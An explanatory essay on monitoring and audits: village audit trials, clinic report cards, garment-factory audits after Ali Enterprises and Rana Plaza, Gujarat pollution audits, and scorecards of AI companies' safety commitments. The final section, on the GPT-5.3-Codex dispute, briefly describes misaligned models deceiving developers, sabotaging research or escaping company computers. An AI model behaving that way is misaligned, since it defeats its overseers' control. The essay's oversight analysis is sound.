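The invitations substantially reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up about three quarters of the spending. Villagers' complaints in Andhra Pradesh followed a similar pattern. When a road has too little gravel, everyone loses a little and each person can leave the complaint to someone else.

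The comment forms reduced theft only where schoolchildren took them home. In other villages, hamlet and neighbourhood heads handed out the forms and could favour their own supporters.

Olken's auditors read their findings to the villagers, and the villagers' reaction was one of the main things an official had to fear. The villagers who came by invitation had no expert findings to discuss unless their village was also due for an audit. The trial therefore doesn't simply show that official audits work better than community ones. An Indian social audit combines parts of both approaches.

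Nearly half of the villages in the trial were due for a special audit, whether or not they received invitations. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also titled *Monitoring Corruption*, analysed these villages separately. They found that the invitations and forms greatly reduced missing spending in villages where no special audit was due, but that the effect disappeared where one was. They argue that residents make less effort to monitor a project when they can rely on official auditors to do it.

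If they are right, Olken's average hides a real benefit, and community monitoring is most useful in places that auditors seldom visit. But they divided the villages years after the original results came out. Researchers who divide data in enough ways will eventually find a pattern by chance, so a new trial would be a better test.

### How well villagers could sense the theft

Residents can object to theft only if they suspect it. *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (Olken, 2009) examines how closely their suspicions matched the amount of money missing from the same road projects.

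Interviewers asked 3,691 adults in 477 villages how likely it was that someone had diverted money from the road project, on a scale from "none" to "very high". About 9% did not answer, and many of them seemed uncomfortable saying there was corruption. Olken counted them as suspicious, which brought the suspicious share to 36%.

Where missing spending was 10% higher, villagers were only 0.8% more likely to be suspicious. These are relative changes, so an increase in missing spending from 24% to 26.4% went with a rise in suspicion from 36% to about 36.3%. If the same relationship held for larger changes, a doubling of missing spending would go with about three more suspicious villagers in every hundred. Olken corrected for errors in the engineers' measurements, which could have hidden a stronger link, but this made little difference.

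This is as close as any of these trials comes to measuring how well ordinary residents detect wrongdoing, but it is not a detection rate. The survey recorded the beliefs of people who had not been shown the accounts or asked to check particular entries. Residents who could compare a muster roll with their own workdays might do far better.

Villagers noticed when the committee reported inflated prices, but not when it reported more material than it had used. Many people know what a load of gravel costs, but even an engineer has to measure a road carefully to tell how many loads it contains. Nearly all the theft was in the quantities, and the committees reported prices that were, on average, slightly below those the surveyors found. Olken suggests that officials may have deliberately hidden the theft where villagers were least likely to see it.

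Using villagers' survey answers to decide where to send auditors could also have sent them to the wrong villages. People in ethnically mixed villages reported more corruption, but less money was missing there. Olken's explanation is that people who trust their neighbours less go to more of the monitoring meetings, which makes stealing harder.

People who thought the village head corrupt were also more likely to suspect the road project. But even after Olken allowed for such views, their answers about the road still gave some information about the missing money.

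### Uganda: a striking result and a larger repeat

The Ugandan trials covered government clinics, where staff were often absent and medicine often ran out. The organisers hoped that residents who knew how their clinic was doing would press the staff to improve.

*Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) studied 50 health facilities and about 5,000 households in nine districts. In the communities chosen for the programme, local organisations presented report cards on matters such as drug supplies, and compared the clinic with others nearby and with national standards. Over three meetings, residents and staff agreed on a plan to fix the problems and monitor progress. The organisers returned six months later.

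A year after the programme of meetings and report cards began, staff were absent less often and patients waited less, even though more of them came. Deaths among children under five were 33% lower than in the comparison communities, a reduction similar to that achieved by some of the most effective health programmes.

Donato and Garcia Mosqueira (2016), in *Power to the people?*, repeated the analysis with the original data and got the same results. But they also found that children in the programme's communities already had higher vaccination rates before it started, so the programme may not have caused the later difference. One of the local organisations had also worked in some of the areas before the trial. When Donato and Garcia Mosqueira allowed for this, the effects on child deaths and children's weight became smaller and less certain. They still found evidence that staff behaved better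 and that more people used the clinics.

In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) tested a programme that copied the original as closely as possible. Their trial began in 2014 and covered 187 health centres and 7,288 households in 16 districts. The programme again used report cards, separate meetings for residents and staff, and a joint meeting to agree on what each side would do. The organisers returned every six months.

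After 20 months they found no effect on child deaths, other health outcomes or the use of the clinics. The trial was large enough to rule out even quite small average effects on all three. Treatment improved slightly, and patients were slightly more satisfied. The clearest practical gain was that clinics in the programme were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of key drugs in the previous three months.

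Residents did not put the expected pressure on the staff. They monitored the staff no more than residents elsewhere did, and they were slightly less likely to think the community would find out if a health worker was careless with patients. Raffler and colleagues conclude that the staff improved because they had seen their own results or felt watched.

The effect on treatment was nearly twice as large where local government officials came to the meetings. Unlike the residents, the officials could discipline the staff, which may have made them more persuasive. But the officials chose whether to attend, so they may have gone to places where the programme would have worked better anyway.

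Residents also had trouble knowing whom to blame. A report card could show that the clinic kept running out of malaria drugs, but not whether the staff had sold them or the government had failed to send them. A labourer who finds a false entry on a muster roll has a much clearer case.

Raffler and colleagues think the earlier trial found a much larger effect mainly because Ugandan health improved over the intervening decade. Nationally, deaths before the age of five fell from 117 per 1,000 children in 2004 to 59 in 2014, so there were fewer for a programme to prevent. Their own data offer some support for this, since the programme did reduce child deaths in the roughly two fifths of areas that had recorded any at the start.

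Chance may also have played a part. A trial with 50 facilities can usually detect only a large effect on child deaths, so when it does find an effect, the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. Donato and Garcia Mosqueira's weaker results for child deaths are consistent with this, but there is no good way to tell how much of the gap is due to chance and how much to better health.

The later programme's limited reach is a less convincing explanation. Although fewer than 20% of households in its villages had heard of the meetings, about 100 people attended the average community meeting, and Raffler and colleagues estimate that the original trial's meetings directly involved only about 6% of local households.

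Giving residents information about staff performance seems to matter more than getting them to attend meetings. Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson (2017), in *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring*, found that the gains from the original programme lasted with very little further support. They also tested a cheaper version that encouraged people to take part but gave them no information on staff performance, and it had no effect on care or health. MKSS had reached much the same view in Rajasthan when it campaigned for copies of official records. However, the larger Ugandan trial suggests that even good information may not be enough.

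### The wider evidence

Raffler and colleagues compare their results with those of similar programmes elsewhere. The death rates are for the country or state as a whole.

| Place and starting year | Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births | More pressure from residents | More use of clinics | Better treatment | Fewer child deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No | No | Not reported |
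| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No | No | Not reported |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Uttar Pradesh, India, 2016 | 78 | Not reported | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The entries for Uttar Pradesh are unclear because Raffler and colleagues credit that programme with fewer child deaths in their text but not in their table.

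The programmes seem to have worked better where health was worse, but six results are too few to be sure, and these places differ in many other ways. The original Ugandan trial is the only one that found more pressure from residents. In Sierra Leone, child deaths fell even though neither pressure from residents nor the measured quality of care increased. More people went to the clinics, which may have been enough to reduce deaths.

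Results outside health care are just as mixed. Raffler and colleagues list four studies with weak effects, including Olken's, and six with more promising ones. A programme in Ugandan schools did much better when the monitoring committee helped design the scorecard than when outsiders wrote it. In Indonesia, the government had some success against theft from a food subsidy by mailing eligible households cards with information about the programme, since households that know how much rice they should get can tell when some is missing.

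A trial of *barazas*, public forums at which Ugandan officials answer questions about roads, schools and other services, produced one of the weaker results. Van Campenhout, Kabunga and colleagues designed the trial, reported in *Community advocacy forums and public service delivery in Uganda* (2021), to test how much the forums' effects depended on the information people received, the discussion and the level of government that held the forum.

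Open Government Partnership's *Social Audits in Service Delivery* (2022) is an annotated bibliography of 28 sources, 17 of them from South Asia, on community audits, clinic report cards and government audits of building projects. It does not combine them into an average effect. Such an average would be hard to use because a labourer who checks a wage roll for false names is doing a very different job from a parent who hears at a meeting that the local clinic is short of drugs.

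## Inspectors paid by the inspected: factories in Pakistan, Bangladesh and Gujarat

A factory that needs to pass an audit to win orders from a foreign clothing brand often chooses and pays the auditing firm. In Olken's road trial, by contrast, the auditors worked for the Indonesian government, and the village committees had no say in which auditors came or how much they were paid. Auditing firms value their industry at more than $300 million, according to Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (2025). The report warns that new European rules on supply chains could entrench such audits despite their poor record.

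### Ali Enterprises: a certificate three weeks before the fire

On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. Three weeks earlier the Italian auditing firm RINA Services had certified the factory under a standard called SA8000.

The clothing trade considers SA8000 its toughest standard, according to Type Investigations' *The Factory Oversight Industry Protects Profits, Not People* (2020). Social Accountability International, a New York nonprofit, created it in 1997. It covers safety, pay and working hours, and factories are expected to pay a living wage within two years of their first certificate. One interviewee told Type Investigations that a certificate nearly guaranteed a factory orders.

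So the inspectors' job included checking fire safety. In a complaint summarised by OECD Watch, survivors and bereaved families, with several unions and campaign groups, argued that RINA should have noticed child labour, forced overtime and deficient fire systems, and should have used its leverage to get these problems fixed before issuing the certificate. One bereaved parent said that hundreds of workers had died because they could not get out (quoted in Clean Clothes Campaign, *Complaint filed against Italian auditor for ignoring fatal flaws in garment factory*, 2018). Just Style (2018) reported that RINA defended its actions. The complaint also concerned a subcontractor (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *NGO coalition files OECD complaint with Italian NCP against auditor RINA*, 2018), so RINA had relied on someone else's work when it issued the certificate.

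In 2020 a Karachi court found that the fire was arson, set after the owners refused to pay extortion money, and sentenced two men to death. No auditor could have predicted the arson, but workers needed a way out whatever the cause of the fire.

The families had little success holding companies responsible. Four of them sued KiK, the German discount chain that bought most of the factory's clothes, but in 2019 a court in Dortmund ruled that they had sued too late. KiK did pay compensation after a long campaign. The case against RINA went to Italy's national contact point, a government office that hears complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. These offices can mediate and make recommendations but cannot order anyone to pay.

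After months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have paid the families and required it to improve its audits, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*. The Italy National Contact Point (2020) then closed the case, recommending that RINA make a "humanitarian gesture" without admitting liability, check more carefully for risks in places such as Pakistan's textile industry, and work for better certification. An Italian trade union on the contact point's advisory committee had asked for the mediator's report to be published, but RINA objected and the report stayed secret.

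The office also told both sides to keep each other informed of their next steps. The complainants later alleged in an open letter that RINA had not answered their requests for updates (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Clean Clothes Campaign writes open letter to RINA*). Eight years after the fire, the process had ended without a public finding on whether the inspectors had done their job.

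### Rana Plaza: nobody had asked about the building

Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing at least 1,138 people. It housed five clothing factories above a bank and some shops. Cracks had appeared in the walls the day before. The bank sent its staff home, but factory managers ordered about 5,000 workers back in, according to *Rana Plaza* (2022), an account by the global union federation IndustriALL.

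Private auditors had visited at least two of the factories in the years before the collapse. They had checked things such as pay, working hours, child labour and fire equipment, but had not assessed whether the building was structurally sound. That takes an engineer, and the codes of conduct they used did not require one. The owner had added the upper floors without permission, and the factories ran heavy machinery and generators in a building designed for shops and offices.

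Survivors and relatives brought a class action in Ontario against Loblaw, a Canadian retailer whose clothes came from the building, and Bureau Veritas, a French firm that had audited factories there. The court dismissed the case in 2017, and an appeal court agreed the following year. The judge reasoned in part that Bureau Veritas had taken on no duty to the workers to check the building, because Loblaw had hired it for a limited audit of working conditions, not a structural inspection.

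The ruling leaves an audit firm safer in court when it agrees to inspect less, though it would be harsh to hold auditors liable for missing something nobody had hired them to look for. The brand can tell its customers that the factory passed an audit, and few of them will ask what the audit covered.

The alleged defects at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi were within the scope of its audit, but the audit form used at Rana Plaza did not cover the danger there, so even an honest and skilled auditor could have completed it correctly without reporting that danger.

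### How factories pass

An inspector who announces a visit gives the factory time to prepare. Managers can unlock fire exits, clear the stairs, send underage workers home for the day, and move rush orders to a workshop that the brand doesn't know about. The auditor then sees conditions that are real only on the day of the visit.

Factories keep records of pay and working hours, so hiding violations in these areas takes more work. Some factories keep one set of books with the real hours, which the payroll office needs, and another showing a legal working week for the auditor. A careful auditor can compare the attendance sheets with records of production or of deliveries at the gate. If workers finished 400 shirts on a Sunday when the factory was officially shut, someone has forged the sheets. Comparing these records takes time, and many audits last only a day or two.

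Workers could expose the forgery, but managers often know who will be interviewed and coach those workers on what to say. The interviews usually take place inside the factory, not at workers' homes as in Andhra Pradesh. A worker who tells the truth may lose their job, and everyone else on the line may lose theirs if the brand cancels its orders.

According to AsiaGlobal Online, auditors have limited power to investigate suspected tricks and, like the brands that hire them, rarely face legal consequences for inaccurate reports. Most audit results also stay private, so errors are hard to discover.

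*Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working* (Judd and Kuruvilla, 2020), by two labour researchers at Cornell University, drew on 40,458 audits in 12 countries and found that about 45% relied on falsified or unreliable information. China and India accounted for 31,652 of the audits, and more than half of those were unreliable. If the 45% is an average over all the audits, at most about 27% of those in the other ten countries were unreliable.

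The unreliable audits reported shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones. A brand that couldn't tell which audits were reliable would therefore tend to think well of the factories that lied. The true share of unreliable audits may be higher than 45%, because the most convincing forgeries probably passed as reliable.

The auditor matters as well as the factory. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers around the world. Short and colleagues found that auditors recorded fewer violations when:

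- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer
- the audit team had been to that supplier before
- the auditors had less experience or less training
- all the auditors on the team were men

Training and experience help because a beginner is more likely to miss a forged time sheet. Auditors who return to the same factory may become friendly with the managers or stop looking closely. All-male teams may do worse because most garment workers are women, and some will not tell a man about harassment or being denied maternity leave.

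But some of these differences may reflect actual factory conditions. A returning team might find fewer violations because the factory had fixed some of them. Suppliers that pay for their own audits might also be better run than the rest. To test whether an auditor's honesty depends on who pays, researchers would have to assign the payer at random and then measure the violations themselves.

### Gujarat: changing who picks and pays the auditor

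An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, did this with pollution. Since 1996 the state had required many of its more polluting plants to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired a private auditor, who measured the pollutants in its smoke and wastewater and reported them to the state regulator. An auditor who reported a violation could expect the plant to hire someone else the next year.

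Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran the experiment for two years at 473 plants. They left 240 of them under the old system. For the other 233, chosen at random, they made several changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent engineers back to a random sample of plants to repeat the measurements, and the auditors knew this could happen.
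4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Engineers also repeated measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, their detection rate was only about 12% (7 ÷ 59).

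The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, which suggests that many were inventing figures that would pass without looking too good. Emissions vary from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest engineer could get different results at the same plant, but those differences should go in both directions.

The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limits. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully when the plant had not hired them. Replacing a few dishonest firms would therefore not have solved the problem.

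The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how much emissions vary between plants. Duflo and colleagues found that the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. The regulator seldom imposed serious penalties except on the worst offenders, so more honest reports probably gave those plants a reason to fear it.

The experiment tested these changes as a package, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Anyone setting up audits would want to know this, including AI companies deciding how to choose and pay their auditors. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors at random across the state.

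Particulate emissions are also easier to check than working conditions. An engineer can return to a chimney a few weeks later and measure it again. By the time a second inspector reaches a clothing factory, a manager may have unlocked the fire exit, and coached workers will probably repeat their answers. Repeat inspections would catch a lazy or bribed auditor, but they might not reveal that a factory had deceived an honest auditor.

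### The Bangladesh Accord

Weeks after Rana Plaza collapsed, clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a binding contract with its own inspection programme. Brands paid for the programme according to how much they bought from the country, so an engineer who failed a factory did not risk losing it as a client. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran it.

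Engineers inspected the buildings, wiring and fire protection, and checked for the structural faults that earlier audits had ignored. The inspectors published each factory's report and repair plan online. Anyone can still check a factory's repair progress on the website, which lists one factory with 2,500 workers and a repair rate of 0%.

The brands also agreed to pay prices high enough for suppliers to afford safe workplaces and to stop buying from factories that refused to operate safely, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* explains. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to arbitration. In 2016 they brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, accusing them of failing to make suppliers fix their factories on time. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs. The brands had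 agreed in advance to accept the tribunal's decision, whereas RINA had been able to walk away from mediation in Italy.

The RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council has carried out the inspections since 2020. A newer contract, the Bangladesh Safety Agreement, sets out the brands' duties. The inspectors distinguish repairs that a factory has reported from repairs they have seen themselves. The council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) gives figures for both as of 30 June 2026.

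| Hazards | Number found | Repaired according to the factory | Repair confirmed by inspectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found at a factory's first inspection | 95,912 | 87% | 81% |
| Found at later inspections | 60,413 | 89% | 81% |
| Boiler faults | 23,871 | 73% | 13% |

The figures in the third column include the confirmed repairs. Regular follow-up inspections of boilers began only in June 2025, so the large gap for boilers does not mean that most factories lied. But anyone who relied on the factories' own reports would have to take most of the boiler repairs on trust. Inspectors found critical faults in 641 boilers. They have confirmed repairs to 51% of these, and the rest are shut down, temporarily or permanently.

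A repair rate of 81% is far higher than the 11% to 16% of missing money that Indian states recovered after village audits. The comparison is rough, because repairing a fire door benefits the factory's owner as well as the workers, while a thief gains nothing by repaying stolen wages. A factory that refuses to make repairs can also lose its foreign customers. Some of the repairs might have happened without the Accord.

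The average also hides some dangerous gaps. Nearly 30,000 of the 156,325 hazards in the first two rows still lack a confirmed repair. For at least one of the high-impact items that the council tracks separately, inspectors have confirmed only 52% of repairs. More than a decade after Rana Plaza, only 665 of about 1,800 factories had dealt with every hazard found in their first inspection, according to The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy*. Industry leaders blamed a shortage of inspectors, slow follow-up visits and the addition of new items to the list. Inspectors did add to the list, finding almost two fifths of the hazards on later visits. Some of these were probably new, and the first inspectors may have missed others.

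All these percentages measure follow-through. Estimating the detection rate would take something like Gujarat's repeat measurements.

Between inspections, workers can report problems confidentially or anonymously through a complaints channel. They had filed more than 4,000 health and safety complaints by November 2025, according to an International Accord statement reprinted with its *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire*. Workers used the channel to report injuries, violence, forced overtime and refusals of sick leave or maternity benefits. Remedies included compensation and disciplinary action against those at fault.

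Some workers also got their jobs back, which matters because firing is the easiest way for a manager to punish someone for complaining. A permanent complaints office can investigate a dismissal and press for reinstatement, while an inspector who leaves after two days can do nothing about a dismissal the following week. The agreement also recognises a worker's right to refuse unsafe work, which the people who had to go back into Rana Plaza did not have in practice.

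IndustriALL counts 1,681 of the complaints made through the channel as successfully resolved. Many of the others concerned matters such as unpaid wages, which the office had no authority to handle.

### Objections from owners and the government

Factory owners and the government of Bangladesh had for years wanted the Accord to leave, and the government argued that its own inspectors could take over. In 2018, after a factory owner went to court, judges ordered the Accord to close its office in Dhaka. A deal with the owners' main trade association, the Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association (BGMEA), kept it open for another 281 days from May 2019, as Just Style's *Fire breaks out in Bangladesh cotton spinning mill* reports. The RMG Sustainability Council took over in June 2020.

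Brands, unions and factory owners have equal representation on the new council's board, according to Apparel Resources' *RSC, BGMEA disagree labour rights supervision*. This gave the owners some control over the people who inspect them. The council also has less power than the Accord did. The Daily Star reported that the council could not legally force brands to stop buying from factories that made no progress on repairs.

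In 2021, FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord extended by three months* reported that unions feared brands would no longer have binding duties. The unions won a new contract that September, the International Accord, which now includes the Bangladesh Safety Agreement. Different bodies therefore hold the powers to inspect and to punish. The council in Dhaka can declare a factory unsafe, but a contract supervised from Amsterdam obliges the brand to act.

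The owners tested their new influence in 2025, after the council's board decided on 20 October to accept complaints about wages, contracts, child labour, discrimination and the right to join a union. The first phase was to cover 58 brands and 1,185 factories. BGMEA told its members not to answer the council's letters on these matters, according to The Financial Express' *BGMEA, RSC at odds over expansion* (2025). Mohammad Hatem, who heads the knitwear makers' association and sits on the council's board, said the council had no authority beyond safety. He also objected to the cost, at a time when brands were not paying suppliers fair prices.

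The complaint about prices deserves some sympathy, because a brand can demand safer factories and cheaper shirts at the same time and leave the factory to pay for both. Brands had promised to pay enough for factories to afford safety, but a repair rate doesn't show whether they did. The owners' objection to the council's authority is weaker, because workers who cannot complain about unpaid overtime have little reason to think they can safely report a blocked exit. By February 2026 the expansion was on hold, and the council planned to restart it with a few selected factories and brands.

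Many factories in Bangladesh remain outside the system. In October 2025 a fire at a clothing factory and chemical warehouse in Dhaka's Mirpur district killed at least 16 people, who were trapped behind locked exits. As far as the International Accord knew, the council was not responsible for inspecting either building. In September 2026 a gas explosion and fire at Pretty Composite Textiles, near Dhaka, killed at least nine. The council's engineers suspect that a spark from a power line near the factory's boundary ignited the gas.

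On 30 September 2026, the Bangladesh agreement covered 1,766 factories with 2.8 million workers, and 248 brands had signed it, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. It expires on 31 December 2026 unless the parties renew it. Before the talks, IndustriALL called for the agreement to cover more workplaces and more kinds of complaint. IndustriALL's general secretary, Atle Høie, wondered publicly whether brands would use the negotiations to weaken the agreement.

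Brands and unions started a similar programme in Pakistan, where the Ali Enterprises factory burned. They have renewed it for 2026, and it will then continue automatically until the end of 2029, according to International Accord's *Brands and Trade Unions Extend Pakistan Accord for Continued Worker Safety Improvements* (2026). The News International's *129 global brands and retailers have joined Pakistan Accord* reported that inspectors in a pilot checked seven Pakistani factories and found none with adequate fire exits.

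## Checking AI companies against their own documents

Watchdog groups are nonprofits that compare companies' conduct with their commitments. Like independent researchers, they rely on what AI companies publish, such as safety frameworks and system cards, and on products already on sale. They don't need permission, so they can start the day a model comes out, but they can find only breaches that leave public evidence.

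### Sixteen companies and eight promises

Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The signatories made eight promises, including to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and publish what their models could and could not do. The White House did not set up a system for checking whether the companies kept their promises.

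Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to answer that question from public documents. The commitments were too vague to score as written, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase quoted from the original text. They applied these indicators to 16 companies, using only material the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024, which excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses.

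One of the phrases was a promise to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with the misuse of a product. The White House text doesn't explain what counts as empowering them. Wang and colleagues decided to give a company the point if it publicly identified such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, and each had to support the score with a source and a quotation. When they disagreed, all four researchers discussed the case and settled on a score.

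Only Google and the chatbot developer Inflection earned this point. Both had described trust and safety assessments before a launch and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools to block malicious users. The other 14 companies scored zero.

A company's total is the percentage of the 30 points it earned. OpenAI scored highest with 25 points, or 83.3%, and Apple scored lowest with four, or 13.3%. The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, took the top six places.

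These totals are less exact than they look. The two scorers initially gave the same answer to 363 of the 480 questions, or 76%, compared with about half if they had guessed at random. Wang and colleagues blame vague wording in the commitments for much of the disagreement. A gap of a few points between two companies therefore means little, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple is too wide to be explained by scorer disagreement.

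### What a zero means

The companies did worst on guarding their model weights. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero, according to the paper's summary. But in the detailed scores, Palantir, a data-analysis company, gets full marks instead of zero, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies with zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the scores don't show that most of the industry leaves its model weights unguarded. Seven of the eight promises did not commit the companies to publishing anything, so a company could guard its weights well and keep quiet about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues also point out that some signatories largely do not develop models and so have few weights to guard.

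OpenAI, for example, scored zero on whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who tries to steal the weights. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists "Insider-Risk programs" among the company's security measures. The listing does not prove that the programmes work. OpenAI may have started them after the researchers stopped collecting evidence, or it may have run them all along without describing them clearly enough.

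When a company publishes nothing about a promise, that is stronger evidence of inaction for some promises than for others. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding people who report flaws in AI systems, and the average score was 34%. A company that offers such rewards has good reason to advertise them, since people can't respond to an offer they haven't heard of. Salesforce ran a reward scheme for security flaws but got no credit because it did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

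A company that promised to report publicly breaks that promise by publishing nothing. Wang and colleagues counted only five of the 16 companies as having published safety evaluations of their main model. The promise allowed companies to withhold results that would be irresponsible to disclose, but it is hard to see how that could justify publishing none. This finding is better evidence of broken promises than the lower scores for guarding model weights.

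High scores can also be misleading. The companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them, but eight of the 16 made no models that produce sound or images and got the points automatically. The other eight averaged 84%.

The researchers also did not subtract points for conduct that undermined a company's efforts. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting sexual exploitation there. The scorecard therefore measures how well a company documents its efforts, and its actual conduct could be better or worse than its score suggests.

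Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months. They praise a web page where Anthropic lists each of its commitments beside what it has done to meet it. Such a page helps outsiders check the company's claims much faster, though Anthropic writes both the commitments and the account of its progress.

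### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, assesses AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. The latest edition (2026) came out in July, used evidence up to 3 June, and covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents and surveyed the companies about matters they seldom disclose, such as protection for whistleblowers. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

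The survey gives a company that publishes little a chance to get credit for its good practices, but the answers are still the company's own account.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta appear in both scorecards.

| Company | Points earned on the White House promises, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Overall grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Grade for sharing information | Grade for existential safety |
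| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | B- | D+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| Google | 77% | C | B- | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | D+ | F |

Existential safety here means how well prepared a company is to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI far more capable than today's. The other five companies got an F for it. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral also got an F overall.

The two scorecards measure different things, so the gap of about 17 months between their evidence isn't the only reason a company can have 80% in one and a C+ in the other. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had documented what it promised. The Index panel asked whether its practices were good enough, so a company that kept every promise could still fail if it had promised too little. The last two columns also show that a company can be fairly open about plans that experts consider inadequate.

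The Index's grades are harder for an outsider to check. Wang and colleagues released a reason and a source for each of their 480 answers, whereas the institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. Several of the experts are well-known critics of the industry. Sneha Revanur, for example, founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation and has publicly disputed OpenAI's account of its own safety rules. A different panel could have reached different grades from the same evidence, though these experts may well be right about the companies.

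### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

A scorecard gives a broad picture, but an authority can act only on a specific breach. The Midas Project, a watchdog group founded by Tyler Johnston, alleged such a breach within days of a release.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model belongs in this category if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large cyberattacks, for instance by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target without help. OpenAI chose the category as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model could do this.

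According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), a High rating under the framework means that OpenAI should tighten its security, prevent outsiders from misusing the model and help others to defend themselves. It should also have safeguards against misalignment when its own staff use the model on a large scale, and the dispute was about this requirement. A misaligned model works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research.

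| | The framework, as Nolan summarises it | The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers the safeguards against misalignment | A High rating in cybersecurity | A High rating "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
| Where they apply | Large-scale use inside OpenAI | Use inside OpenAI |
| Whether they applied to GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes, because OpenAI treated it as High | No, because OpenAI had no evidence of long-range autonomy |

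Long-range autonomy is the ability to work independently over a long period. In a system card note, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It conceded that readers could think every High model needed the safeguards, and promised to clarify what it meant in future versions.

OpenAI did not claim to have the safeguards anyway. It had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but the monitoring was delayed, so it could not stop harm as it happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be enough for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use. The two sides therefore agreed on most of what the company had done but disagreed about what its own rule had required.

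The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and thereby California's SB 53, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). The group answered OpenAI's defence by pointing out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently, so the company could not be sure that the new one lacked long-range autonomy. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

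OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had gone through the company's full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy. The company based its conclusion about autonomy on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

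Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account of the Midas Project's findings, that two other close readers of such documents agreed: the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. All these critics had followed OpenAI closely for some time, and OpenAI had subpoenaed both Encode and the Midas Project the year before.

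OpenAI's rule makes sense as a policy, because a model would probably need to be able both to hack and to work alone for a long time to escape from the company's computers or secretly sabotage its research. But a sensible rule may still differ from the one OpenAI had published. On that question, the note in the system card counts against OpenAI, because the company concedes there that people could reasonably read the framework as the Midas Project did.

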